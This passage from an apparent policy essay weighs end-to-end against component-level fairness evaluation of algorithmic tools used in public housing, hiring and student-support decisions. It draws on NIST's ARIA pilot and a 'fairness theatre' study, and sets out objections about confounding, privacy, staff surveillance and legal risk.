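Several published frameworks organise these methods, but they use "end-to-end" in different senses. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) sets out an end-to-end framework for internal audits, which Galdón-Clavell describes as extending auditing across the development of an AI system. A developer could audit every stage of development without tracing any applicant's case through to a decision.

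Weidinger and colleagues (2023) distinguish three layers of evaluation: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and its wider effects on society. For the housing tool, these would cover its recommendations on test applications, what officers do with them, and perhaps who ends up living where. Weidinger and colleagues argue that most evaluation stops at the first layer. A later survey of 791 evaluation measures similarly found that most of them assessed models and their outputs.

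Lam and colleagues' framework for assurance audits (2024) pays more attention to the organisation and its accountability. Galdón-Clavell cites all three frameworks as groundwork for her Barcelona audit, which she describes as the first independent end-to-end fairness audit of a semi-automated hiring system at a public employment agency. Her description suggests that these ideas have rarely been applied to live decisions about people.

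NIST's ARIA programme has gone further in testing how people use AI, but it has not tested this in settings where they make decisions about others. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot that tested seven applications from five organisations at three levels. In model testing, evaluators gave each application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for a task in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions". The tasks were to find out about a television series without spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip.

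Example results from NIST (2025) show that an application's risk score can differ between testing levels. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, one meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing but 3.56 in field testing, based on assessors' labels. An application for the television task scored 2.29 in model testing and 3.58 in field testing. Some of the difference may come from the prompts and the questions that assessors answered, which differed between levels. The model test for the television task used only three prompts.

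A similar field test of a hiring tool would need recruiters as the testers and a record of what happened to the candidates. ARIA remains active. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind. In August, it had released a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for comment until October.

### The case for testing the tool alone

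Component evaluation has four advantages that none of these methods fully provides. One is that evaluators can test a tool before it affects anyone, as Amsterdam did when it ran its fraud model on old applications.

Testing the tool alone is easy to repeat and can isolate a cause. If two test applications differ only in the applicant's sex, any difference in the output must come from the tool. Buyers can also compare two products tested on the same data, whereas a result from another council partly reflects that council's officers.

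The comparison is most useful before an organisation buys a tool, because it may be unable to fix the tool afterwards. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Fairness Theatre*, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Colleges buy systems that predict which students will not complete their courses, so that advisers can contact them early. The researchers tried six ways of reducing disparities without changing the underlying model, mostly by adjusting its scores, as a college might if its vendor did not give it access to the model.

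The adjustments moved mistakes from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to judge whether it was disadvantaged. The researchers call it "fairness theatre" when the measures on a college's dashboard converge while the mistakes students experience stay the same or get worse. They recommend counting those mistakes directly, by recording which struggling students never reach an adviser's list and which students take up an adviser's time without needing help.

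The researchers used a research model and simulated the vendor's restrictions at one college, so they treat their findings as indicative. The findings still support Galdón-Clavell's advice to secure access to test results before buying. They also give deployers a reason to examine the rest of the decision process. The council in the example may be unable to alter its vendor's model, but it can change its rules on documents and incomplete forms.

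### Objections to end-to-end evaluation

Confounding is the most serious scientific problem. A gap between groups may reflect differences between the applicants instead of how the council treats them, and no record contains everything that matters. Comparing people with similar recorded needs helps, as do blind second reviews. Randomising access to the tool gives a sound estimate of its effect, but does not show whether the remaining gap between groups is justified.

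Missing demographic data can prevent the comparison, as it did for sex and race in DWP's analysis. An organisation can ask optional demographic questions, as some UK employers do, or use data from a national statistics office, as in the DUO audit. If it can do neither, it can publish the range of ratios possible given the missing data, though that range may be too wide to be useful.

Linking someone's ethnicity or disability to a full history of decisions also creates a privacy risk. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation cannot legally share without consent, and that times and other details can identify people even without names. Storing group data separately and releasing only rounded totals, as in the DUO audit, reduces the risk, but rounding makes figures for small groups less precise. For example, if four of 40 people were selected,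 rounding to the nearest ten would change the four to zero.

Staff may reasonably see a log of their decisions as surveillance. An evaluator needs to tell officers apart to explain a gap like the one in Kentucky, but can do this with codes instead of names. The council could also promise not to use the data for appraisals.

Logging may also change officers' decisions. If only overrides require a reason, a busy officer can save time by agreeing with the tool, which encourages automation bias. The council could also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements. The evaluations of DUO and Allegheny County did not measure how record-keeping affected staff, so they offer little guidance on the size of this effect.

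Stage-by-stage results can help to assign responsibility for bias, although some people worry that evaluating a whole process lets the vendor and the staff avoid responsibility by blaming each other. Responsibility is often unclear before any evaluation. At both organisations that Broccia and colleagues studied, nobody was explicitly responsible for checking that recruitment followed the intended steps. In the housing example, the vendor would answer for the ratio of 0.92 and the council for the document rule. Responsibility for automation bias is harder to assign, because it depends on both the tool's design and the officers' working conditions. The vendor and the council could agree in the contract who must monitor it.

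Measuring a disparity also creates evidence that someone can use in court, and some New York employers may have withheld their bias audits for that reason. The Dutch government's compensation for students shows that not measuring has risks too, but one case will not persuade every organisation's lawyers. While evaluation is voluntary, the organisations that expect bad results have the most reason to avoid it.
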